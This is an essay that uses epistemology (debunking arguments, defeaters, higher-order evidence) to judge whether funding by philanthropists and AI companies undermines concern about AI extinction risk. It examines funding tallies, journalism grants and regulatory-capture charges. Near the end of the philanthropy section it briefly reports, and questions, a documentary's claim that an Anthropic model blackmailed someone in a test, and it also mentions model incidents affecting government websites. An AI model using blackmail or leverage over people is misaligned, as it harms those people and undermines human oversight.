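# Does it matter who paid? Debunking arguments, the genetic fallacy and funded beliefs about AI risk

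## What it takes for a belief's cause to count against it

AI risk concern is the belief that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, and that this deserves serious attention now. Critics often say that people hold this belief because rich donors or AI companies funded it, or because their social circle rewards it. This is a debunking argument, an argument that a belief has lost its justification, or never had any, because of what caused it. Defenders tend to answer that the critics are committing the genetic fallacy, which means accepting or rejecting a claim solely because of its origin, when that origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Each label fits some arguments about money. Working out which label fits a given argument takes a few distinctions from epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, and these are easier to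 see in a case unrelated to AI.

Suppose a doctor recommends a new blood-pressure drug to a patient. The drug's maker has paid her $40,000 over two years to give talks. She had no part in the drug's main trial, but she has read the results. The trial gave the drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000, and there were 60 strokes in the drug group and 90 in the placebo group. The patient then finds out about the money. How, if at all, should that change what the patient believes about the drug?

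That depends on what he wants to know. If he wants to know how far to trust the doctor, given that he hasn't read the trial and has only her word to go on, the payment matters a good deal. If he wants to know whether she is justified in believing that the drug works, the payment matters if it affected how she read the evidence, which is a question of fact that nobody can settle by looking at the cheque. If he wants to know whether the trial's numbers support the drug, the payment makes no difference, because sixty strokes against ninety is the same result whether she got $40,000 or nothing.

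An objection about money can target the believer, the listener or the argument itself. People can easily make a case against one and draw a conclusion about another, for instance by going from "he shouldn't just take her word for it" to "the drug doesn't work".

The maker may also have paid for the trial, in which case the money may have influenced the numbers. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, an entry in an online catalogue of bad arguments, distinguishes an argument's premises from its reasoning. The source of a premise can matter to whether anyone should accept it, but the source of the reasoning can't, because a reader can check for herself whether the conclusion follows. "Sixty strokes against ninety" is a premise. Somebody had to count the strokes, and a reader who can't recount them has to trust that person. Most arguments that look open to inspection rely on some trust of this kind.

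### Causes, reasons and defeaters

"Why does the doctor believe that the drug works?" can be a request for the cause of her belief or for her reason, meaning the consideration on which she bases it. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a guide to the philosophical literature, gives the example of Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains why she has the beliefs, but she has no reasons of her own for them. The doctor's fee might work a bit like the lesion, by making her feel warmly towards the company and therefore confident about its pill.

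But a fee can also work through reasons. Suppose the money paid for a trip to a conference, where the trial data persuaded her. She would never have believed in the drug without the money, but her reason for believing in it is still the data. "She only believes it because they paid her" is then true in the sense that the money helped cause her belief, but that doesn't count against the belief. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* illustrates the difference between a belief's causes and the evidence it is based on with an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. A man unexpectedly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills tea on his leg and forms the belief that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia is part of the cause of that belief, but his evidence for it is the pain.

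Cases are harder to judge when a belief has both a good reason and a bad cause. The same entry discusses Keith Lehrer's superstitious lawyer, whose client is accused of eight gruesome murders. The evidence shows that the client committed seven, and everyone assumes he committed the eighth. The lawyer, who has complete faith in his cards, believes he didn't because the cards say so. The lawyer then works out a long chain of reasoning that clears the client of the eighth murder. He sees that it is correct, but the case is so horrible that the reasoning alone could never have persuaded him, and only the cards sustain his belief. Lehrer thought the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced, because he thought a belief that rests entirely on the cards isn't justified. A doctor who can recite the trial, but whose confidence rests entirely on the fees, is in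 much the same position, and Goldman's verdict seems the better one for her. Whichever verdict is right, other people can still use the lawyer's reasoning or the doctor's trial.

Justification makes a belief reasonable to hold, but it is separate from truth. Bondy and Carter point out in *Well-Founded Belief* that holding a belief for bad reasons does not make it false. A doctor who would say anything for $40,000 may happen to be recommending an excellent drug. A scrupulous colleague who has never taken any money may also draw the sensible conclusion from a well-run trial and be wrong, because the trial's result was a fluke.

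Philosophers call information that takes justification away a defeater. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits John Pollock with separating two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion, without showing the conclusion false. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* has an example of each:

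- Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, and the owner tells her that there are no sheep in it. That rebuts her belief.
- A visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, and the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them. That undercuts the visitor's belief. The widgets may well be red, since red things also look red under red light, but their looking red no longer shows it.

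For the patient, a second, larger trial with as many strokes on the drug as on the placebo would be a rebutting defeater. The news about the fee is an undercutting one. It moves him back towards where he stood before the doctor spoke, but by itself it gives him no reason to think the drug fails. The fee would count against the drug as well only if he had further evidence, such as good evidence that drug companies pay doctors mainly to push drugs that can't sell on their results.

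### What the doctor learns and what the patient learns

The doctor can learn from the payment too. If she reads that doctors who take such fees tend to overrate the sponsor's drugs, she has higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has judged the evidence. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026), in *Higher-order evidence and legal cross-examination*, retell an example from the philosopher David Christensen in which a resident diagnoses a patient and prescribes treatment, and then a nurse points out that the resident has been awake for 36 hours. The patient's illness hasn't changed, but the resident should be less sure of the diagnosis and go back over it.

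The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, is a pilot called Aisha who correctly works out from her dials and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs a pilot's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Her problem goes deeper than the factory visitor's, because he can still say that he responded sensibly to what he saw, while she has to wonder whether her dials ever supported her conclusion.

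But someone reading the same dials from the ground has no such worry, because the doubt is about Aisha and not the data. Similarly, the fee gives the doctor a reason to recheck her reading of the trial, but gives no such reason to an unpaid colleague reading the same trial.

A cause of the doctor's belief that doesn't bear on its truth is what philosophers call an irrelevant influence, and everyone's beliefs are full of them. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, argues that they matter only when they give someone good reason to think she is mistaken. In her main example, experimenters show people data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and the data look compelling. Afterwards an email explains that half the participants first watched a video with subliminal cues that biased them towards that reading. Nobody learns which half they were in, so each participant now has about a 50 percent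 chance of having been biased, rather than just the possibility of bias that everyone faces. A participant can't conclude that she was in the other half because the data were compelling, since the cues would have made them look compelling anyway. On this account, the fee counts against the doctor's belief only if she has some evidence that fees like hers do sway people, not merely because it might have swayed her. The better that evidence is, the less confident she should be.

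Not every philosopher accepts this. Some say that Aisha should go on believing that she has enough fuel, since that is what her dials show, while also believing that she has probably reasoned badly. Others say that she should disregard the warning. Both views have real arguments behind them (her oxygen supply doesn't affect her fuel gauge), but their defenders have to explain why heading out over the Pacific would seem so reckless.

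The patient's problem is different, because he can't recheck anything. He is relying on testimony, which means taking a person's word as evidence rather than checking an argument himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes that a great deal of what anyone knows about history, science or politics comes this way. If people ignored everybody with an interest, they would therefore know very little. The patient can instead give her word less weight.

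Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines when this is fair. One of his examples, again from Christensen, is a school music contest. You think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel, the man in the next seat thinks the opposite, and then you find out that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion without assuming that you were right about Kirsten. Ballantyne then supposes that the father is also a professional contest judge, with special training in avoiding favouritism. Being Aksel's father is no longer enough to show that his verdict is biased. The doctor's patient should likewise ask what might counteract any bias the doctor has, such as a hospital panel that makes her defend her prescriptions.

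Ballantyne also mentions, in a footnote, a distortion that can occur even when nobody is biased. A sensible juror knows that a lawyer will look for experts who favour her side, and may discount an expert for that reason even if the expert is honest. If the drug's maker pays only doctors who already liked the drug, its money changes nobody's mind, and the doctors are as justified as they were before. But a patient who hears from five of them and none of the doubters gets a false picture of medical opinion, so he has a reason for caution that the doctors don't have.

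### Three claims inside "it was bought"

Still, debunking arguments are not inherently fallacious. *Debunking arguments* (Korman 2019) opens with a reader who believes a book about events on a distant planet, then learns that its author wrote it as fiction and had no information about any such planet. The reader should stop believing it, and the reason is entirely about the book's origin, because nothing connects the author's words to the planet. Korman also stresses that such an argument can't show by itself that the belief is false, since the novelist might have got everything right by chance.

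The argument over AI has the same structure but involves far more money and politics. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its donors fund work on AI risk. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Few people outside these circles cared where concern about AI risk came from until it began to affect laws. Opponents then started using its origins to attack it. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and an opponent of regulating it, said in November 2025 that donors had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI.

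By autumn 2026, the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and the quarrel had spread well beyond Sacks. Mathur's *P(doom)* (2026) describes a September post from an X account linked to the US Department of War, which vowed that the country would "NEVER" be an effective altruist one. Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), from the opposite end of politics, treated the executives' warnings as a way of diverting attention. Alexander (2026) replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the executives had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

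People on all sides of this say, or deny, that the concern "was bought". The phrase runs together at least three claims.

The most literal version of the objection is that money caused the belief. On this view, some people think AI might kill everyone because a grant, a salary or a circle of friends made it comfortable to think so. To test that, we would want to know what these people believed before the money arrived.

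A different claim is that money made the belief prominent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that rich technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions that the risk was serious, and that this supplied people to AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, likewise says that the debate did not arise organically. This could be true even if no grant ever changed anyone's mind. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel discusses Coxon, a young programmer who quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction. Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt and says it began before he worked at any AI company, but objects that an organised network helped make the resignation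 famous. If he has the facts right, Coxon formed his belief without the backing that later helped publicise it.

The last claim is that the belief is therefore false or unjustified, and most of the trouble lies in that inference. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the agreement of some wealthy people "isn't an argument against" the risk. He is right, though his point doesn't refute the claim about prominence. Sacks's charge was mostly about prominence, and even a complete record of every grant would not make it evidence that AI is safe.

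Who paid can still matter to a listener. If someone takes AI risk seriously mainly because so many experts seem to, he should care whether donors decided which experts he heard. To cast doubt on the experts' own beliefs, a critic has to show that the money affected their judgment. Casting doubt on their arguments requires finding either a mistake or a premise that readers are taking on trust from someone with a reason to slant it.

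## The claim that philanthropists bought concern about AI risk

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has given the most detailed argument that money made concern about AI risk prominent. David Sacks cited her work when he accused donors of manufacturing distrust of AI.

Weiss-Blatt set out the core of this claim in *2023*, a Techdirt article looking back on what she called the year of AI panic. She thought a "well-oiled" machine, paid for by a few rich donors, had produced alarm that a newspaper reader could easily have taken for spontaneous concern among experts. Two open letters had brought talk of human extinction into the news that year. The first, published in March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI, asked AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The second, which ranked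 the danger from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, came from the Center for AI Safety. By her count, the center got over 90 percent of its money from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. People who expected catastrophe were soon speaking to the US Senate and the House of Lords.

Weiss-Blatt describes a machine with many parts that look independent. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) gives an example from a documentary film about AI. The film places the technology critic Tristan Harris between the pessimists and the enthusiasts, but his Center for Humane Technology had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups worried about existential risk. Viewers who take his opinion to be independent of the pessimists' may be mistaken.

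Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quotes a news report that Open Philanthropy had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI and biosecurity researchers at RAND, Georgetown University and other think tanks that advise the government. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, recalls a 2023 Politico report about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a group Open Philanthropy "effectively created". Horizon had paid for fellows who worked on AI in the offices of Democratic senators.

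The charge is that a handful of people with the same view of the future paid for the researchers, the advocates, the policy staff and some of the reporters. A senator's aide might then hear the same worry from a think tank, an open letter and a newspaper, and reasonably conclude that many people had come to it independently. This can happen without anyone lying, as when a drug company pays only doctors who already like its drug.

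### What the totals count

Weiss-Blatt's estimate of the money has grown almost sixfold in under three years. In the Techdirt article, she put it at half a billion dollars since 2014, mainly from Open Philanthropy. The rest came from three smaller funders, including the Future Fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. She took the figures from grants the funders had made public, and said she had excluded money for nearer-term concerns such as privacy, fairness, disinformation and jobs.

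The next jump came from a change in what she counted, not from a sudden doubling of donations. *Test Information Space*, an online collection of bookmarks, preserves an undated X post in which she explains that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had omitted $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. With that included, she wrote, the totals were closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

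In October 2026 she put the total at $2.879 billion:

- about $2.034 billion from Coefficient Giving
- $486.2 million from the Future of Life Institute and its network
- $216 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances
- about $143 million from everyone else

Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 70 percent of that. This supports her case, since it means the staff of one foundation, spending mostly one couple's fortune, could have shaped the whole field through their own choices.

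The figures for the Future of Life Institute are harder to interpret. The institute alone contributed $665 million to the earlier tally, while its whole network contributes $486.2 million to the later one, so the two tallies can't be measuring the same thing. A nonprofit's assets, the money it has paid out and the money it expects to pay out are three different sums. Adding up grants can also count the same money twice. If a foundation gives $1 million to a fund, and the fund passes it on to a charity, the two grants total $2 million, but the charity received only $1 million. To use the $2.879 billion as a measure of influence, one needs to know how much of it recipients have already received, with each dollar counted once.

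Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of grants depends on AI companies listing on the stock market. The hope of a grant next year might well affect what somebody says today, but it can't explain the headlines of 2023. The relevant spending is what donors had made by then, and for a long time it was very little. Worldwide spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017 and perhaps $40 million in 2019.

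The total also includes money for research, not just publicity. Weiss-Blatt's map of the recipients includes university labs as well as campaigners, and Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy also funded technical research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A grant to study how to make a model follow instructions has a different purpose from one meant to frighten the public. Weiss-Blatt could fairly answer that research grants also produce experts for reporters to call, but that influence is indirect, and the size of a grant is a poor guide to the size of its effect.

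### Sacks and the opinion polls

Sacks took the argument to a much larger audience in November 2025. According to Roytburg, he wrote on X about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and said that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had changed the American debate. As evidence he cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

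The 44-point gap is hard to attribute to the donors, as Sacks wanted his readers to do, partly because the poll question was about benefits and harms in general rather than extinction. Adelstein, the student who defended effective altruism to Roytburg, said that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. Weiss-Blatt left bias and jobs out of her first total because the money she was tracking had gone elsewhere. If Adelstein is right, the poll mostly measures worries that these donors were not paying anyone to spread.

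Weiss-Blatt's own reporting counts against Sacks. Reletter's listing of her newsletter, *AI PANIC*, summarizes a 2026 issue on a study of which AI risks might move the public to act. According to the summary, years of warnings about human extinction "failed to resonate with the public". Whether the donors tried and failed to persuade the public or never tried to reach it, their campaign is a poor explanation of why Americans distrust AI.

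The comparison does not show that messaging shifted the American figure rather than the Chinese one. In September 2026, during the quarrel over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Bass (2026) complained in an X post about the volume of American alarm and remarked that "China is keeping messaging tight." If messaging can move opinion that far, tight messaging could have raised the Chinese figure, just as alarm could have lowered the American one. The two countries also differ in politics, press and recent economic history, any of which might affect how people feel about a new technology.

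Changes in American opinion over time would be better evidence. If optimism about AI had fallen as the grants grew, but held steady in similar countries where these donors spent little, Sacks would have a decent case. A single comparison between the United States and China barely supports his claim. The case about Washington and the newsrooms is stronger, because the grants there are on record.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that science and technology had greatly improved human life and that AI could speed up both research and economic growth. The spokesperson added that AI posed "some unprecedented risks" and that "leaders across the political spectrum" shared this view. The reply didn't address the polls. It reasonably answers the idea that the foundation hates technology, but it is weaker against the main charge. Sacks and Weiss-Blatt think the money helped to produce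 the agreement among leaders, so pointing to that agreement won't persuade them.

Adelstein answered that the network is "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics suppose. The hundreds of organisations on Weiss-Blatt's map use similar language, but that doesn't show that anybody coordinates them. This is a good reply to the claim that there is a plot. But Weiss-Blatt describes a movement built from the top down, and that description could be accurate without any coordination, because groups that never speak to each other will still tend towards the same views if the same few funders chose them.

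### The dispute over Tarbell's reporters

The critics' most concrete example comes from journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which launched in 2022, pays early-career reporters to cover AI in established newsrooms, including Bloomberg, *Time* and the *Los Angeles Times*. In autumn 2025, one of its fellows wrote a story for NBC News revealing that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. Tani reports that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. One of the nonprofits in the story, the Future of Life Institute, had helped to fund Tarbell. NBC added a note to the article disclosing the connection.

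Civic Tech Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the center's backers. They are the three largest funders in Weiss-Blatt's tally.

The harshest version of the complaint is Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in a partisan newsletter. Besides the fellowships, Tarbell gives grants for individual stories, and the newsletter puts the average at more than $7,600, with some as high as $20,000. Much of the article is abuse of Moskovitz's politics, but it also makes a serious argument. A panel of judges scores the applications, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. The article argues that whoever picks the stories to fund exercises editorial power before any reporter starts writing. On this view, a donor can influence coverage without editing a reporter's copy, because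 he has helped to choose the reporter.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* notes that NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. A newsroom that is cutting staff can keep an AI reporter if someone else pays the salary, and the funder also has some say over which subjects survive the cuts.

Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, told Tani that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write, and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and the parent company of *The Verge* said that the fellows answer to the newsrooms' own editors. A spokeswoman for Coefficient Giving said that the foundation plays no part in decisions about coverage. Even the hostile Washington Examiner article says that fellows' stories go through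 the same fact-checking as everyone else's. Tani thought that fellows had produced real scoops, including some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but that editors should hesitate before taking in reporters whose salaries come from an organisation with a point of view. A leading thinker on media ethics declined to give him an opinion, citing ties to one of the organisations involved.

Crosson may well be telling the truth about the firewall, but that wouldn't answer the argument about selection. Although the firewall stops donors from changing a story, it has no effect on the stories that nobody wrote because no grant was available.

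How much a reader should care who paid the reporter depends on the story. The source of the reporter's salary makes no difference to whether OpenAI sent those legal threats, and according to Tani the company was not objecting to the reporting itself. But when a long feature quotes six experts on whether AI might kill everyone, the reader has to trust the reporter to have chosen a fair sample of experts, so it is reasonable to want to know who selected the reporter.

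The NBC story wasn't about extinction either. To show that Tarbell has made concern about AI risk more prominent, someone would need to compare how often its fellows and other reporters on the same beat bring the subject up. Neither Tani nor the Dossier article does this. The question will matter more as the sums grow. Tani's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026) reports that Tarbell has pledged that amount by the end of 2027, with grants going directly to newsrooms. OpenAI funds journalism too. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) describes a further $5 million for the American Journalism Project, plus $3 million in technology credits, over two years. An OpenAI executive told Axios that the partnerships show that the technology can benefit society, so this funder has a point of view about AI too.

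### The charge as a numbered argument

Without the names and the sums, the charge comes to this:

1. Donors gave large sums to people who voiced AI risk concern.
2. The money made the concern prominent.
3. It would have done so whether or not the risk was real.
4. So the prominence of the concern is no evidence that the risk is real.

The grant records are enough to establish the first premise, and nobody seriously disputes it. It could be true even if the donors didn't give anyone the idea. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces the field to what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. By 2005, well before Weiss-Blatt's totals start in 2014, its staff had decided that such a machine might wipe people out, and they turned to preventing that, with modest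 help from a small group of private donors.

To support the second premise, a critic has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the donors had spent their money on something else. Campos and Schiff offer some support for the premise. They think closeness to major donors helps to explain how the movement grew in influence in the 2010s, and they describe it as led by an elite, unlike the mass campaigns over climate change. But they also say the movement reached the mainstream after generative AI had become popular. Weiss-Blatt's own history of 2023 includes causes that did not depend on grants. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A few months later the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published his unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and newspapers began competing for the most alarming headline.

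Money was probably one cause among several. When the chatbots arrived, the people who had been worrying about AI for years already had offices, staff and letters ready to sign, and donors had paid for much of this. So premise 2 looks plausible for the press and for Washington but, judging by Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, false for the general public.

The first two premises would also be true of many real dangers. Malaria kills people, and donors pay for campaigns that make it more prominent than it would otherwise be in countries where nobody catches it. These premises can be true whether or not the funded belief is correct, so the argument depends on the third.

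Bass states the third premise outright. He says the donors hold a large stake in Anthropic, so they have more to spend on warnings as the company grows, and the warnings get louder "independent of objective facts". But he concedes in the same passage that AI "might be getting scarier" as Anthropic becomes more powerful. An AI company's shares tend to rise when its systems become more capable, and more capable systems may be more dangerous, so even on his account the growth in warnings is not fully independent of the facts.

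Premise 3 could also fail because of the donors' own judgment. If the staff of Coefficient Giving looked into the arguments before paying anyone, and would have spent the money on something else had the arguments been plainly bad, then the grants reflect an assessment of the evidence, though perhaps a poor one. To defend premise 3 in full, a critic has to claim that this assessment was worthless or that nobody made one.

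Audiences also judge the arguments they hear. A senator can listen to a well-funded advocate and decide that the argument is silly, and if senators do this often enough, money buys less attention for bad ideas than for good ones. The critics have some evidence on this point. The Techdirt article says that many signers of the March 2023 letter did not believe in an existential risk and signed to draw attention to other problems with AI. Counting every signature as a vote for the danger of extinction would therefore have overstated how many signers believed in it.

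Premise 3 can therefore be partly true. To see what follows if it is, suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is real. He also thinks the subject would become this prominent 80 percent of the time if the risk were real and 40 percent of the time if it weren't. Its prominence should then raise his estimate to about 18 percent, because 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.36) is roughly 0.18. Then he learns about the donors. If he decides that, with so much money behind it, the subject was 90 percent likely to become prominent either way, its prominence is no evidence for or against the risk, and he goes back to 10 percent. If he decides the chances were 90 percent with a real risk and 80 percent without one, he ends up at about 11 percent.

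The numbers are made up, but no version of premise 3 lowers the listener's estimate below 10 percent. That would require prominence to be more likely when the risk is unreal than when it is real, as it might be if donors preferred to fund false alarms. None of the critics' figures bear on whether this is so, which leaves the critics with an undercutting defeater. If the listener reached 10 percent by working through the arguments himself, he can stay there.

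So the four steps don't show that the risk is not real, and anyone who wants to show that has to argue about AI. Weiss-Blatt does so in her review of the documentary, for instance, where she disputes its claim that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail somebody without any prompting. She says the researchers pressed the model hard and went through hundreds of prompts before they got that result. If she is right, the experiment is weaker evidence of danger than the film led its audience to think, and it would be just as weak if no philanthropist had given any money.

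## The claim that AI companies promote fear of extinction for profit

Other critics blame AI companies rather than philanthropists. They say the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI are serving their business interests when they warn that AI might escape human control. This charge comes from both the right and the left. In *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, published in *The American Conservative*, Coulter (2026) said that AI companies benefit from alarm about AI. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) argued from the left that the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how they are governed.

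Alexander, who thinks the whole idea is false, identifies three motives that critics attribute to the companies: to advertise how powerful their product is, to draw attention away from the harm it already does, and to get rules that keep smaller rivals out. Each motive would lead to different behaviour, so the evidence for one may be much better than for another.

### Fear as advertising

An AI system powerful enough to wipe out humanity could presumably do a company's routine work too. A warning about extinction may therefore promote the product without sounding like a boast. We would expect a company using fear in this way to give more frightening warnings in public than in private, to make the most of any evidence that its systems are dangerous, and to stop if the warnings began to hurt it.

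Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September, says he saw the reverse. The Washington Times (2026) quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible to the press but express their fear in private. He is only one witness, but he spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic also passed up a chance to make its models look dangerous. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a gathering with President Trump in late September without disclosing safety incidents in which the company's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials on October 8 and then published the news in a Friday evening blog post. It says it briefed the government once its reviews were complete. Whatever the reason for the delay, companies release news on Friday evenings when they hope people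 will miss it. A critic could answer that a vague future catastrophe makes a better advertisement than a real incident on a government website. That may be so, but this objection is closer to the charge of distraction.

The warnings have hurt the companies' standing in Washington. Curi spoke to lawmakers and White House advisers who regard AI leaders as a political liability, and Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the warnings to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Alexander says that plots of this kind would be "incredibly dumb", and warning customers of catastrophe does look like a dumb way to advertise. But companies often run bad campaigns, so the damage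 doesn't prove that the warnings weren't planned as advertising.

The charge is more plausible if the intended audience is investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a possible market worth $30 trillion. Investors might well take a warning that AI is dangerous as a sign that it is valuable. Someone could test whether Anthropic is counting on this by comparing what it tells investors about extinction with what it tells senators. But if fear sold AI, more of the people selling AI would use it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have both been dismissive of the danger, and Nvidia has still attracted plenty of investors.

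### Fear as a distraction

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues for the distraction motive by comparing AI companies with tobacco companies. He works for AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that monitors automated decision-making. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific findings against smoking. They decided to keep asking for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives have the same aim but pursue it by talking up a harm that might happen later, whereas the cigarette makers cast doubt on one that was already happening. He adds that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents.

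The comparison with tobacco is less damaging than it first looks. If people expect companies to understate the dangers of their products because of the tobacco industry's record, then an AI executive who says his product might kill everyone is breaking the pattern, and the critic has to explain why. Kayser-Bril argues that the executives feared laws about present harms more than laws about future ones.

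Kayser-Bril supports the claim with a sequence of events. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives backed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause while politicians were busy with discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. None of those executives then stopped work. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States, and within months she was pushing to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that anyone agreed on this in a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that the executives saw that the story was working and kept telling it.

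This sequence fits his theory, but it fits others too. An executive who sincerely wanted a pause might still refuse to stop while his competitors carried on. Von der Leyen could have softened her stance on the Act because companies complained about its cost, even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

If talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does today, attention to that harm should fall as the talk spreads. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set the argument out formally and then check whether attention has fallen. One premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives who want to regulate themselves, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for systems that don't exist yet. The other premise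 is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

They find little support for either premise. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the boom and the increase in worry. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates because they are rich and powerful, and in other industries such people have usually played down risks. Google apologised for biased pictures from its Gemini model in 2024 and took the feature offline, which suggests that companies worry about present harms when their brand is at stake. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of catastrophe had distracted him from present harms. Attention to one danger also does not always reduce attention to another.

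Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", though they accept that some distraction is possible. For example, a regulator who worries mainly about today's AI might insist on cleaning bias out of training data, while one who worries about extinction might think that a waste of effort.

One of these researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to wonder whether the examples are a fair sample. They leave out the European events that trouble Kayser-Bril. The paper also deals mostly with effects. An executive can try to distract lawmakers and fail, so evidence that lawmakers stayed focused on deepfakes doesn't show what the executive intended.

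### Fear as a way to shut out rivals

Alexander calls regulatory capture the most popular of the three stories. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as an industry co-opting regulation so that it puts private welfare ahead of public welfare. Ahmed's *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* (2026), in the British paper *Byline Times*, accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. The charge predates 2026. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng as saying that some large companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

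David Sacks has become the best-known advocate of this charge. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported his claim that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. He repeated it when Amodei published proposals for Congress on November 30. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the proposals, which included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators working inside the labs. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Sacks called this obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that big labs can absorb such fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, while the many businesses making small custom models cannot.

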